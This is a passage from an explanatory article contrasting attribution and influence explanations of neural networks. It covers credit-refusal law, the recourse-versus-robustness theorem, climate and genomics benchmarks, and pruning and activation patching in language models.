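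The notice does not have to help the applicant much with recourse. The CFPB does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also does not require lenders to say what would have changed the decision. The applicant in our example might receive a notice that lists only "length of credit history" and "income".

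The commentary's two methods also require each factor to have its own score. A neural network generally has no such scores, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. The CFPB accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results, but integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree when features interact, so it isn't clear what the results should be similar to.

The CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on complex models. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders that use AI not to rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms unless those reasons were specific and accurate. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists that circular as withdrawn. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives 12 May 2025 as the withdrawal date of an earlier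 circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms.

The duty to give reasons doesn't depend on those circulars. The CFPB also amended Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the core changes concerns the reasons for a refusal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* and National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* list the same three changes, which cover discrimination claims based on unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders must still give reasons that accurately describe the factors they scored, but they have less official guidance on how to do so for a neural network.

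### Variations in a person's data in European law

European law comes closer to requiring influence explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

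The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. An Austrian court found the explanation insufficient. Even a true statement about the weights would have left out most of what she wanted to know, because the weights in a linear model are influences, and two people scored with the same weights can lose points on different factors.

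A court in Vienna then appointed an expert to decide what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. In the loan example, the bands for the card balance are such intervals, and the applicant could use them with the formula to find her own recourse.

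The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied, in a form they can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the company to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

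This describes influence over a finite step rather than attribution. But by writing "could", the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed this kind of explanation without requiring it. The Court likewise wrote in its press release that such information "could in particular be appropriate", and added that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. A clear attribution might also meet that standard.

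The variations the Court had in mind also need not offer recourse. It held that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. The customer's data included her date of birth, address and sex. She can't change her date of birth, but if she learned that a different date would have got her the contract, she might have grounds to object. She would never learn this from a search limited to feasible changes.

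Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when they are significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Main elements" suggests attribution more than influence, but the article doesn't specify a comparison group or a way to measure which elements are the main ones.

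### Recourse and robustness

For some models, no method can give every refused person advice that works and also give similar people similar advice, though both goals seem reasonable. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* for any explanation that assigns one number to each feature. They call all such explanations attributions, so their result covers gradients. It also covers counterfactual explanations, which describe a changed input that would have received a different decision.

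Suppose that a person with features x can move a distance of at most δ, and let φ(x) be the list of numbers in their explanation. Fokkema and colleagues define the two properties as follows:

- Recourse sensitivity: if the person can reach some input y that improves the outcome by enough, the explanation must point from x towards such an input. In symbols, φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0. If no such input exists, the explanation can be anything.
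- Robustness: φ is continuous, so the explanation never jumps when x changes slightly.

The definition of recourse can also include limits on what the person can change. Some features may be impossible to change, and others may change only together. For example, someone who moves to another city for a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of residence.

The conflict can arise with a single feature. An example is the model f(x) = x² and a person who can change x by at most 1 and wants to raise the output by at least 0.5.

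1. Moving 1 to the right raises the output by 1 + 2x, which is enough if x is at least −0.25.
2. Moving 1 to the left raises it by 1 − 2x, which is enough if x is at most 0.25.
3. Below −0.25, only a move to the left works, so φ(x) must be negative. Above 0.25, only a move to the right works, so φ(x) must be positive.
4. If φ is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere from −0.25 to 0.25.
5. At that point, the person could succeed by moving either way, but an explanation of zero points nowhere. It therefore isn't recourse sensitive.

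The theorem extends this argument to more features and to other goals that depend only on the outputs before and after the change. It excludes trivial cases, such as a goal that everyone has already met. For every such goal and every δ above zero, there is a continuous model for which no explanation has both properties. Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem in most non-trivial models, since x² has it, but the theorem doesn't show that every model does.

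Influence and attribution can both fail to provide recourse. For attribution, if a model scores people by x² and a higher score is better, the gradient is 2x, and SmoothGrad gives the same result. A person at x = 0 therefore gets an attribution of zero, even though raising or lowering x would improve their score.

For integrated gradients, they use f(x) = e^(−x²), a bell curve that peaks at zero, and a person who wants to lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is f(x) − 1, which is negative everywhere except at zero. Someone at x = 2 who read the minus sign as advice to reduce x would move towards the peak and raise the output. The attribution is correct, because the output at x = 2 is lower than at the baseline, but it doesn't show which way to move x. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem on recourse is another reason not to read attributions as directions.

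A counterfactual explanation that looks for the nearest successful change always provides recourse where recourse exists, but its advice can differ sharply between similar people. Suppose a model has two features and refuses everyone inside a circle. The shortest way out is directly away from the centre, so two almost identical people on opposite sides of the centre receive opposite advice.

Van Erven's failed attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch transport card inspired a further test. Its system accepts a portrait if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and of the background is large enough. For one rejected portrait, the gradient-based methods and one of two versions of LIME indicated a change that would help. For another, the gradient-based methods gave every pixel a score of zero, which happens when the person and the background are equally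 bright on average. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and the other version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive one. None of these explanations helped, although darkening the background would have worked.

Attributions of zero are correct for such a portrait when the baseline is a black image, because the portrait has no more contrast than the baseline. But the portrait's owner still can't learn from them what to do.

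Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse should take priority over robustness when the two conflict. This seems right, because giving similar people different advice does little harm if the advice works for each of them. In the loan example, a lender might advise an applicant who is two points short to earn $2,000 more, and a slightly poorer applicant to pay down a credit card. Both could succeed, though they might find the difference arbitrary if they compared advice.

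One remedy they suggest is to give each person every change that would work, not just one. Robustness is then easier to achieve, since both applicants could see both options. Another remedy is to use a model simple enough to avoid the conflict. Advice to move to the nearest accepted input has both properties if a person can change any feature and the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. Linear models meet this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues consider it too restrictive for most uses.

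### How people respond to explanations

We can't determine mathematically whether people understand an explanation or act on it. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns et al., 2018) and Dodge et al. (2019) compared "input influence" explanations with "sensitivity" explanations. These names can mislead, because the input-influence explanations list how strongly each factor counts for or against a person, which is closer to what we call attribution here. The sensitivity explanations describe how different a factor would have to be to change the decision, which is influence over a finite step.

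Both studies measured how just or fair the decisions seemed to participants. Binns and colleagues found that the style of explanation mattered mainly when participants saw several styles. Dodge and colleagues found that different styles were better at exposing different kinds of unfairness. These results bear on whether people accept or challenge a decision, but they don't show which explanation would help someone reverse it.

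A larger experiment tested whether explanations help people judge a model. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, recruited 796 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant made ten comparisons between two models that predicted Airbnb prices. They saw a prediction from each model, its error and a bar chart of the most important features, then chose the model they expected to be more accurate on new listings.

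One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Dinu and colleagues tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. Some participants saw SHAP scores, others saw explanations taken directly from one of two kinds of linear model (ridge or lasso), and a control group saw random numbers presented as importance scores. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

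| Explanation | Overall | 27 features | 19 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 61.6% | 69.5% | 52.6% |
| Random numbers | 54.8% | 60.2% | 49.5% |
| Lasso | 54.2% | 54.3% | 54.1% |
| Ridge | 50.9% | 46.7% | 55.1% |

With 27 features, people who saw random numbers did better than people who saw either linear model's explanation. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants with no other useful information may have picked the model with the smaller displayed error, which was correct in six of the ten examples. They conclude that the explanations were marginally useful and sometimes led to worse decisions.

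The table compares SHAP scores, which are attributions, with the coefficients of linear models, which are influences, but the explanations belonged to different models, and some pairs of models were much easier to tell apart than others. With 27 features, the two models explained by SHAP had accuracy scores of 0.65 and 0.29 on the test listings, while the two ridge models had 0.61 and 0.46. With 19 features, the ridge models differed by less than 0.01, so neither was much better than the other. SHAP's higher percentage may be largely due to these gaps in accuracy rather than to the type of explanation.

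The participants also had nothing at stake in the models' predictions. People's goals can change which explanation they want, even for the same model. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts house prices. A seller may want to know how to raise the value of a house, while an estate agent may want to know why the prediction differs from their own estimate. The seller's question calls for influence, while the agent's is closer to attribution, with the agent's own expectations as a kind of baseline.

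Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people without technical training about four decisions in health, safety, finance and education. The participants selected and sorted cards showing twelve forms of explanation, including feature attributions and counterfactual examples. This is a good way to learn what people ask for, but it doesn't measure whether they then make better choices.

People's reports about an explanation can be a poor guide to what they learned from it. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. Explanations improved people's sense of how well they understood a model, but had mixed effects on tests of that understanding and no positive effect on how fair people thought the system was. A refused applicant could therefore feel well informed by a list of reasons and still not know that paying down a credit card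 would get her the loan. A better way to test for recourse would be to ask applicants to propose a change and then run the model to see whether it works.

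## Which serves scientists who use networks to study climate and genomes?

Both scores serve these scientists, but for different questions. Climate researchers use attribution to find which regions account for a predicted temperature, and influence to find where a small error in today's weather data would most change a forecast. Geneticists who want to know what a mutation does need influence measured over a finite step, while those looking for the DNA sequence patterns a network has learned usually use attribution. Neither score shows whether a feature carries information about the climate or the genome, because a network may use a feature only to cancel noise in another.

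### A climate benchmark with known contributions

Climate scientists rarely know the correct explanation of a prediction. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore invented a climate for which they did. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. The values were anomalies, or departures from the normal temperature for the season, and they had the same correlations between places as real observations. Each grid point had its own function Cᵢ, and the quantity to predict was the sum:

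y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function consisted of straight pieces with different slopes and equalled zero at xᵢ = 0. With a map of zeros as the baseline, grid point i therefore contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ).

They trained a network on 900,000 of the maps. It explained just over 99% of the variance in y on the other 100,000. For each of these test maps, they correlated each method's scores with the true contributions across the grid points.

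| Method | Kind of score | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Influence | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Influence | about 0 |
| Gradient times input | Attribution | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | Attribution | about 0.8 |
| Ablation of one grid point at a time | Attribution | about 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (basic rule) | Attribution | about 0.8 |

As in Koenen and Wright's simulations, the ground truth here is itself an attribution, so gradients score zero because they measure sensitivity, not because they are faulty. Even if every Cᵢ were a straight line and the gradient were exactly right at every grid point, the correlation would average zero, because warm and cold anomalies are equally likely and reversing the sign of every anomaly reverses every contribution but leaves every slope unchanged. Mamalakis and colleagues agree that gradients may be suitable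 for estimating sensitivity. They knew the true slopes and could have tested this, but report no such test.

Integrated gradients and ablation would both return Cᵢ(xᵢ) exactly if we applied them to the true function, because it has no interactions. The correlations of 0.8 must therefore fall short of 1 mostly because the network had learned a slightly different function. Explanations of a network can noticeably misrepresent the system it models, even when its predictions are almost perfect.

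### A separate correct answer for each score

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, ran the fairer test, which had one correct answer for influence and others for attribution. They trained a network to forecast the three variables of the Lorenz system a short time ahead. This system is a set of three equations from a simplified model of convection that became a standard example of chaos. They also calculated, from the equations alone, how strongly each forecast variable should respond to each starting variable.

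These derivatives were the correct answer for the gradient. Multiplying them by the starting values gave the correct answer for gradient times input and relevance propagation, and integrating them along a path from a baseline gave the correct answer for integrated gradients and the Shapley value. The sizes of the scores had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching answer, excluding one variant of relevance propagation, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with the answer to a different question.

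They also found that the scores agreed least with the equations in the stable parts of the system, where the network forecast best. Small errors barely grow there, so a network can forecast well even if its derivatives are wrong. The Lorenz system is an unusually easy case because it has only three variables and its equations are exact, while researchers who study the real atmosphere have only approximate equations to check against.

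In deeper networks, noise can make both kinds of score hard to read. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a convolutional network to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, in simulated weather maps. The gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients all produced maps too noisy to interpret. Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and a mixture of two relevance-propagation rules gave clearer maps that highlighted winds near the rivers experts had marked. These clearer maps may not be correct, since there was no known answer to check them against and the network classified only 62% of the test maps correctly.

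### How weather forecasters use influence

Meteorologists worked with gradients long before they used neural networks. They pair a physical weather model with an adjoint model, which calculates how sensitive one forecast quantity is to each starting value. Forecasters use it to trace errors and to decide where extra observations would help most. A neural network's backward pass gives the same information.

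Higgs and colleagues review several such uses. Baño-Medina and colleagues compared an AI model's gradients with a physical model's adjoint for the cyclone Xynthia. In both, the main driver of the storm's growth was the same narrow band of moisture. Vonich and Hakim used gradients through GraphCast, an AI weather model, to correct the starting conditions of forecasts, which reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. Attribution would be less useful for this, because it can give a region a large score for being far from the baseline even if a small correction there would change nothing.

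A network's exact gradient can also be wrong about the atmosphere. Tian and colleagues found that GraphCast's gradients exaggerated the effect of moisture about tenfold compared with a conventional weather model. Forecasters can detect such errors by comparing the gradients with those from adjoint models. Influence has a practical advantage in this field because attributions have no equally well-established physical counterpart.

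### Which baseline for a warming planet?

Many climate questions are comparisons, such as why this year is warmer than the nineteenth-century average. They call for an attribution, and the comparison determines the baseline. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network on simulated maps of yearly temperature from 1850 to 2100. From each map, it estimated the global average temperature that greenhouse gases and other outside causes would produce without natural fluctuations. For a simulated 2022, it predicted 15.4°C. They explained this one prediction against four baselines:

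| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Where the largest attributions were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of zeros | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| Simulated 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

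Integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, but the maps differed greatly between the four baselines. With a map of zeros as the baseline, the attributions mostly reflect the warmth of the tropics and subtropics, which is of little use to someone studying climate change.

The high latitudes had almost no attribution against the 1850–1880 baseline, even though they had warmed a great deal since then, so their average influence on the network's output must have been small. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there fluctuate too much for the network to rely on them. The map therefore shows which regions the network used, rather than where the planet had warmed.

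The example of sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) from the first section also lacks a stated baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues divide the output itself and credit x₂ with all of it at (0, 0), although both attributions are 0 with a baseline of zero. Dividing the output itself doesn't even have a unique answer, because we can write the same function as

[sin(x₁) + 1] + [cos(x₂) − 1]

At (0, 0), the first bracket is 1 and the second is 0, so x₁ now gets all the credit. The derivatives are 1 and 0 whichever way we write the function. The 2021 benchmark avoids the problem because each Cᵢ is zero at the baseline. According to the appendix to the later paper, Cᵢ(xᵢ) is the contribution of xᵢ for any Cᵢ when the baseline input is zero, but that is true only if Cᵢ(0) = 0.

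Changing units can also move the baseline without anyone noticing. Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero, which is the freezing point of water in Celsius but absolute zero in kelvins. If rainfall rises by 0.1 mm per degree, the influence is the same in both units, but a temperature of 20°C contributes 2 mm in Celsius and about 29 mm in kelvins.

### Changing one letter of DNA

A geneticist may find that a patient's DNA differs from the usual sequence by one letter and want to know whether the difference matters. More than 98% of the variation observed in humans lies outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and the effects of this variation are hard to work out. Networks can help because they learn to predict measurements, such as gene activity, from the sequence of letters A, C, G and T.

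In-silico mutagenesis means making the mutation on a computer. The researcher runs the network on the original sequence, changes one letter, runs it again and subtracts:

effect of changing position i to letter b = f(x with b at position i) − f(x)

This is influence over a finite step, like the changes a loan applicant could make. Each position has three alternative letters, so scanning 1,000 letters takes 3,000 extra runs of the network. The gradient gives a faster estimate. Networks usually represent each position by four numbers, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Changing an A to a C lowers one number by 1 and raises another by 1, so the effect is roughly the derivative for C minus the derivative for A. This estimate can be inaccurate because a mutation always takes the full step, and the gradient may change along the way.

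An attribution doesn't answer the geneticist's question. With a baseline of zeros, gradient times input and integrated gradients give a score of 0 to every absent letter, including any that a mutation could introduce. Comparing the letter that is present with the average of the alternatives doesn't help either. Suppose the output is 10 with an A at some position, 4 with a C, 5 with a G and 9 with a T. The A contributes 4 compared with the average of the other three letters, but replacing it with a T lowers the output by only 1.

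Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) use this kind of comparison on a large scale in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind network, reads a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of measurements along the sequence. It matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting variants' effects. The table shows how closely its predictions correlated with the measured effects of variants that researchers already considered likely causes.

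| Measured effect of the variant | Correlation, with direction | Correlation, size only |
|---|---|---|
| How accessible the DNA is to proteins | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Binding of the protein SPI1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Gene activity | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Much of the agreement comes from predicting whether the measurement goes up or down. For SPI1 binding and gene activity, the predicted size of an effect is a poor guide to its real size.

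Agreement with laboratory results can be even worse. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* compared AlphaGenome's predicted changes in gene activity with the measured effects of variants. The correlation was −0.17, and the predictions were barely better than chance at distinguishing variants that had an effect from those that didn't. The experiment tested pieces of DNA outside their normal place in the chromosome, so it may not have measured quite what the network predicted. Still, in-silico mutagenesis can show exactly how a mutation changes the network's prediction even when the mutation affects the cell differently.

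Researchers can also use the method to design DNA. *BEND 2.0* (2026) uses AlphaGenome to choose single-letter changes that should alter gene activity on one version of a sequence but not on the others. Each candidate's score is its predicted effect in the desired direction minus the average size of its unwanted effects. An attribution to the existing letters couldn't rank these candidates.

### Finding the motifs a network has learned

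Geneticists also want to know which patterns a network detects. A motif is a short pattern of letters that recurs across the genome, often because a particular protein attaches to it. To find motifs, researchers commonly calculate contribution scores with a method such as DeepLIFT, using shuffled versions of the sequence as baselines. They then collect the high-scoring stretches from many sequences and group similar ones.

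Mutating one letter at a time can miss a motif that occurs twice. Suppose a gene is active if a protein can attach to at least one of two identical sites. The network adds up the signals from the sites, and its output levels off at 1, like the function min(x₁ + x₂, 1) in the discussion of removal tests. A mutation that destroys one site then changes nothing, so in-silico mutagenesis gives every letter in both sites a score of zero. That score is right for a patient with one mutation, but a researcher looking for motifs could wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use this one. DeepLIFT, with a baseline that has neither site, gives each site ½, which reveals the motif. It also takes far fewer calculations than mutating every letter.

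The division of labour isn't strict, since Avsec and colleagues also used in-silico mutagenesis to study motifs. They applied it to the sequence around a mutation that activates the cancer gene *TAL1*, with and without the mutation, and compared the important letters with a known binding motif of the protein MYB. The method works well when the sequence has no backup copy of the motif. They also used gradients to link genes to enhancers, stretches of DNA that can raise a gene's activity from a distance.

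A score's name is not enough to tell whether it measures attribution or influence. *The Dark Regulome* (2026) uses in-silico mutagenesis to calculate a "Regulatory Influence Score", but it replaces an entire stretch of DNA with blanks. This is ablation, so the score is closer to an attribution.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) combines influence and attribution. It contains predictions for about 9 billion variants, one for every possible single-letter change to the human genome. Before its release in September 2026, researchers had to run such a model one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory, as Fortune (2026) reports. The atlas first gives each variant an impact score, which measures influence, and then attributes that score to contributions that add up, for example from gene activity or from splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin the copy of a gene.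 A doctor asking about a mutation can therefore see its predicted impact and what contributes to it.

Researchers at the Broad Institute and their colleagues used the impact score to find an overlooked variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. The underlying predictions suggested that the variant created a faulty splice site, and experiments confirmed it. This is a good example of the two scores complementing each other, although Google DeepMind doesn't report whether researchers do better with both than with the impact score alone.

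### When a feature only cancels noise

A scientist may want to know which measurements carry information about the thing they study. Neither score answers this, because both give non-zero values to a suppressor variable, such as the noise-only sensor in the earlier example:

x₁ = signal + noise, x₂ = noise

The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 5 and the noise is 3, the sensors read 8 and 3. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 8 and −3.

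Haufe and colleagues (2014) raised this problem for linear models of brain recordings. They distinguish a filter, the weights that extract a signal from the sensors, from a pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). For a linear model with output y, one can estimate the pattern from data:

aᵢ = covariance of xᵢ and y / variance of y

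If the noise is independent of the signal, x₂ has no covariance with the output, and its pattern value is zero.

In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) extended the idea to deep networks. They separate three things an explanation can show. The function, which the gradient measures, is how the network responds to its input. The signal is the part of the input that varies with the output, and the attribution is how much that part contributes to the output. Their method PatternNet estimates the signal by passing the output back through the layers using patterns instead of weights. PatternAttribution estimates the attribution by multiplying each pattern value by the corresponding weight.

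| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −3 |
| PatternNet | 5 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 5 | 0 |

The last two rows match only because the weight on x₁ is 1. In general, PatternNet's scores are in units of the input and PatternAttribution's are in units of the output.

These methods work perfectly here, but less well in deep networks. Mamalakis and colleagues tested PatternAttribution on a network that judged whether circles or squares covered more of an image. In two examples, its scores correlated at about 0.4 with the true contributions, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for integrated gradients. PatternAttribution gave positive scores even to shapes that counted against the network's answer.

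The gradient and the attribution still describe the model correctly, since it does use the second sensor. If that sensor failed and read 0, the output would jump from 5 to 8. An engineer who relied on the pattern would see that its entry for x₂ is zero and might not maintain the sensor. The pattern shows only an association. A barometer's reading, for example, changes as a storm approaches but doesn't cause the storm.

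The same problem could arise in the climate example. El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, was under way in the simulated 2025, yet the comparison with 2022 gave that region little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned to disregard El Niño when estimating the warming from outside causes. But another network could have used the tropical Pacific as a suppressor variable, subtracting the warmth that El Niño had spread to other regions. The tropical Pacific would then have had a large influence and a large attribution. A scientist who took either as evidence that El Niño drives long-term warming would have been mistaken, even though the scores were correct.

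## Which serves people who prune, trace or steer the inside of a network?

Attribution is usually the better guide for pruning and tracing, because both depend on what would happen if a unit's activation moved from its present value to zero or another reference value. Steering means pushing an activation up or down while the model runs, often far beyond its normal range, so people who steer need to know how the output responds to the push, which is influence over a finite step. In all three tasks, people can also make the change and rerun the network, so they mostly use scores to choose which changes to try.

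### What deleting a unit costs

Pruning removes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Deleting unit j takes its activation from zⱼ to zero. If the output is roughly linear in that activation, it falls by about

zⱼ · ∂f/∂zⱼ

This is activation times gradient, an attribution with a baseline of zero. As in the investment example, a unit with a large gradient may contribute little, because its activation may be close to zero. Pruning by gradient alone could therefore delete the wrong unit.

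People who prune often use the training loss, the measure of error that training minimises, as the quantity of interest. If a unit affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights, its activation times its gradient equals the sum of those weights, each multiplied by the loss's derivative with respect to it. At the end of successful training, these derivatives average about zero over the data, so the unit's signed score does too. Taking the absolute value on each example before averaging prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling.

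In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared pruning criteria on five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They deleted rows of weights, each of which computes one number from a layer's inputs. For each criterion, they ranked all of a model's rows together and deleted the lowest-scoring 30% and, in a separate run, the highest-scoring 30%. They then measured the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 66 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 66 equally likely tokens. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

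| Criterion | Perplexity without the lowest-scoring rows | Perplexity without the highest-scoring rows |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (size of weights × typical size of inputs) | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 830 | 8.3 million |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Combined ranking of the last two | 66 | 1.5 million |

A good criterion has a low number in the first column and a high number in the second, so the attributions did far better. Average activation and Wanda ignore the later layers, as activation level did in Leino and colleagues' experiments. They were also the most consistent criteria, but their rankings were poor even though they barely changed whether Eswar and colleagues used 8 text samples or 128.

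The experiment didn't include the plain gradient, so it doesn't compare attribution with influence. The closest evidence for that comparison is still Dhamdhere and colleagues' ablation test on images, in which gradient times activation predicted the damage much better than internal influence did.

Much of the attributions' advantage came from choosing the right layers. As a control, Eswar and colleagues deleted as many rows from each layer as an attribution method had, but picked the rows within the layer at random. With the layer counts from integrated gradients, perplexity was 1,301 for random rows and 98 for the rows the method chose. With those from relevance propagation, it was 459 for random rows and rose to 830 for the chosen ones. On this model, relevance propagation seems to have identified layers where some rows could be deleted, but not which rows to delete.

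Attributions are better for choosing layers because, unlike activations, they are in the same units in every layer. Wanda's original version also scores individual weights rather than whole rows, so the gap in the table probably exaggerates its weakness in normal use. But attribution can help within layers too. *Task-specific Compression for Multi-task Language Models using Attribution-based Pruning* (2022) ranked units separately in each layer, pruned every layer at the same rate, and still beat the other pruning methods in most cases.

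None of the criteria made it safe to delete 30% of the rows without retraining. With the combined ranking, LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 39% on eight tests, compared with about 28% for guessing.

*Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs* (Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance propagation both to compress language models and to find the parts responsible for a behaviour. The two tasks can share a method because both involve measuring what happens when a part is removed.

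### Activation patching and its approximation

A circuit is a small part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. Most language models are transformers, which pass a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers. Attention heads in each layer copy information from one token to another, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream.

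Researchers use activation patching to look for circuits. A common test case uses sentences like "When Ben and Anna went to the shop, Ben gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Anna".

1. Run the model on this prompt, x. The quantity of interest is the score for "Anna" minus the score for "Ben".
2. Run it on a reference prompt, x′, with the two names swapped, so that the right answer is "Ben".
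3. Run it on x again, but replace the activation of one component n with its value from the reference prompt.
4. Record how much the quantity of interest changes.

effect of n = f(x with n set to n(x′)) − f(x)

This is ablation that replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt instead of with zero. The component does produce the new activation on some text, which partly answers the objection that removal creates unnatural states. The combination of that activation with the others may still be unnatural.

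Activation patching needs a separate run for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. In 2022, Neel Nanda proposed a cheaper estimate called attribution patching:

estimated effect of n = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂f/∂n, with the gradient taken at n(x)

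Apart from the sign, this is an attribution, because it multiplies the component's influence at the original prompt by the component's distance from the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component at once. Kramár and colleagues trace the formula back to earlier papers, including one on pruning image networks. Replacing n(x′) with zeros gives the pruning criterion above with its sign reversed.

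### Where the approximation fails

Attribution patching assumes that the gradient stays constant all the way to the reference value. Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which this assumption makes the method miss important components.

Saturated attention is one case where attribution patching can badly underestimate an effect. An attention head scores each available token by comparing its "key" with the current token's "query", then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and set how much the head draws from each token. With two tokens, if the first token's score exceeds the second's by s, the first token's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose patching a key lowers s from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88. Attribution patching instead multiplies the slope at s = 8, which is 0.00034, by the change of 10 in s, and so predicts a drop of only 0.0034.

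This is the levelling-off problem again. Kramár and colleagues solve it by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other situation is cancellation, which occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

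To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, recalculate the estimate, and average the absolute values of the results. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 1.00, so the component no longer looks unimportant. The method needs an extra backward pass for every layer. Of three components whose rankings it corrected dramatically, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits this explanation, but the third had no direct effect.

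The version with both corrections is called AtP\*. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, ordinary attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any alternative they tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of those components.

### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula's difference in activation but replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), takes about as much compute as attribution patching.

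RelP's coefficient holds part of some non-linear functions constant. For example, many transformers use activation functions of the form z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) depends on z and lies between 0 and 1. RelP holds Φ(z) constant, so the coefficient for this function is Φ(z). This is the function's output divided by its input, which equals its average slope between 0 and z. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would use the same average here. RelP therefore uses an influence averaged over a finite change in z, although the change starts from zero and not from z's value on the reference prompt.

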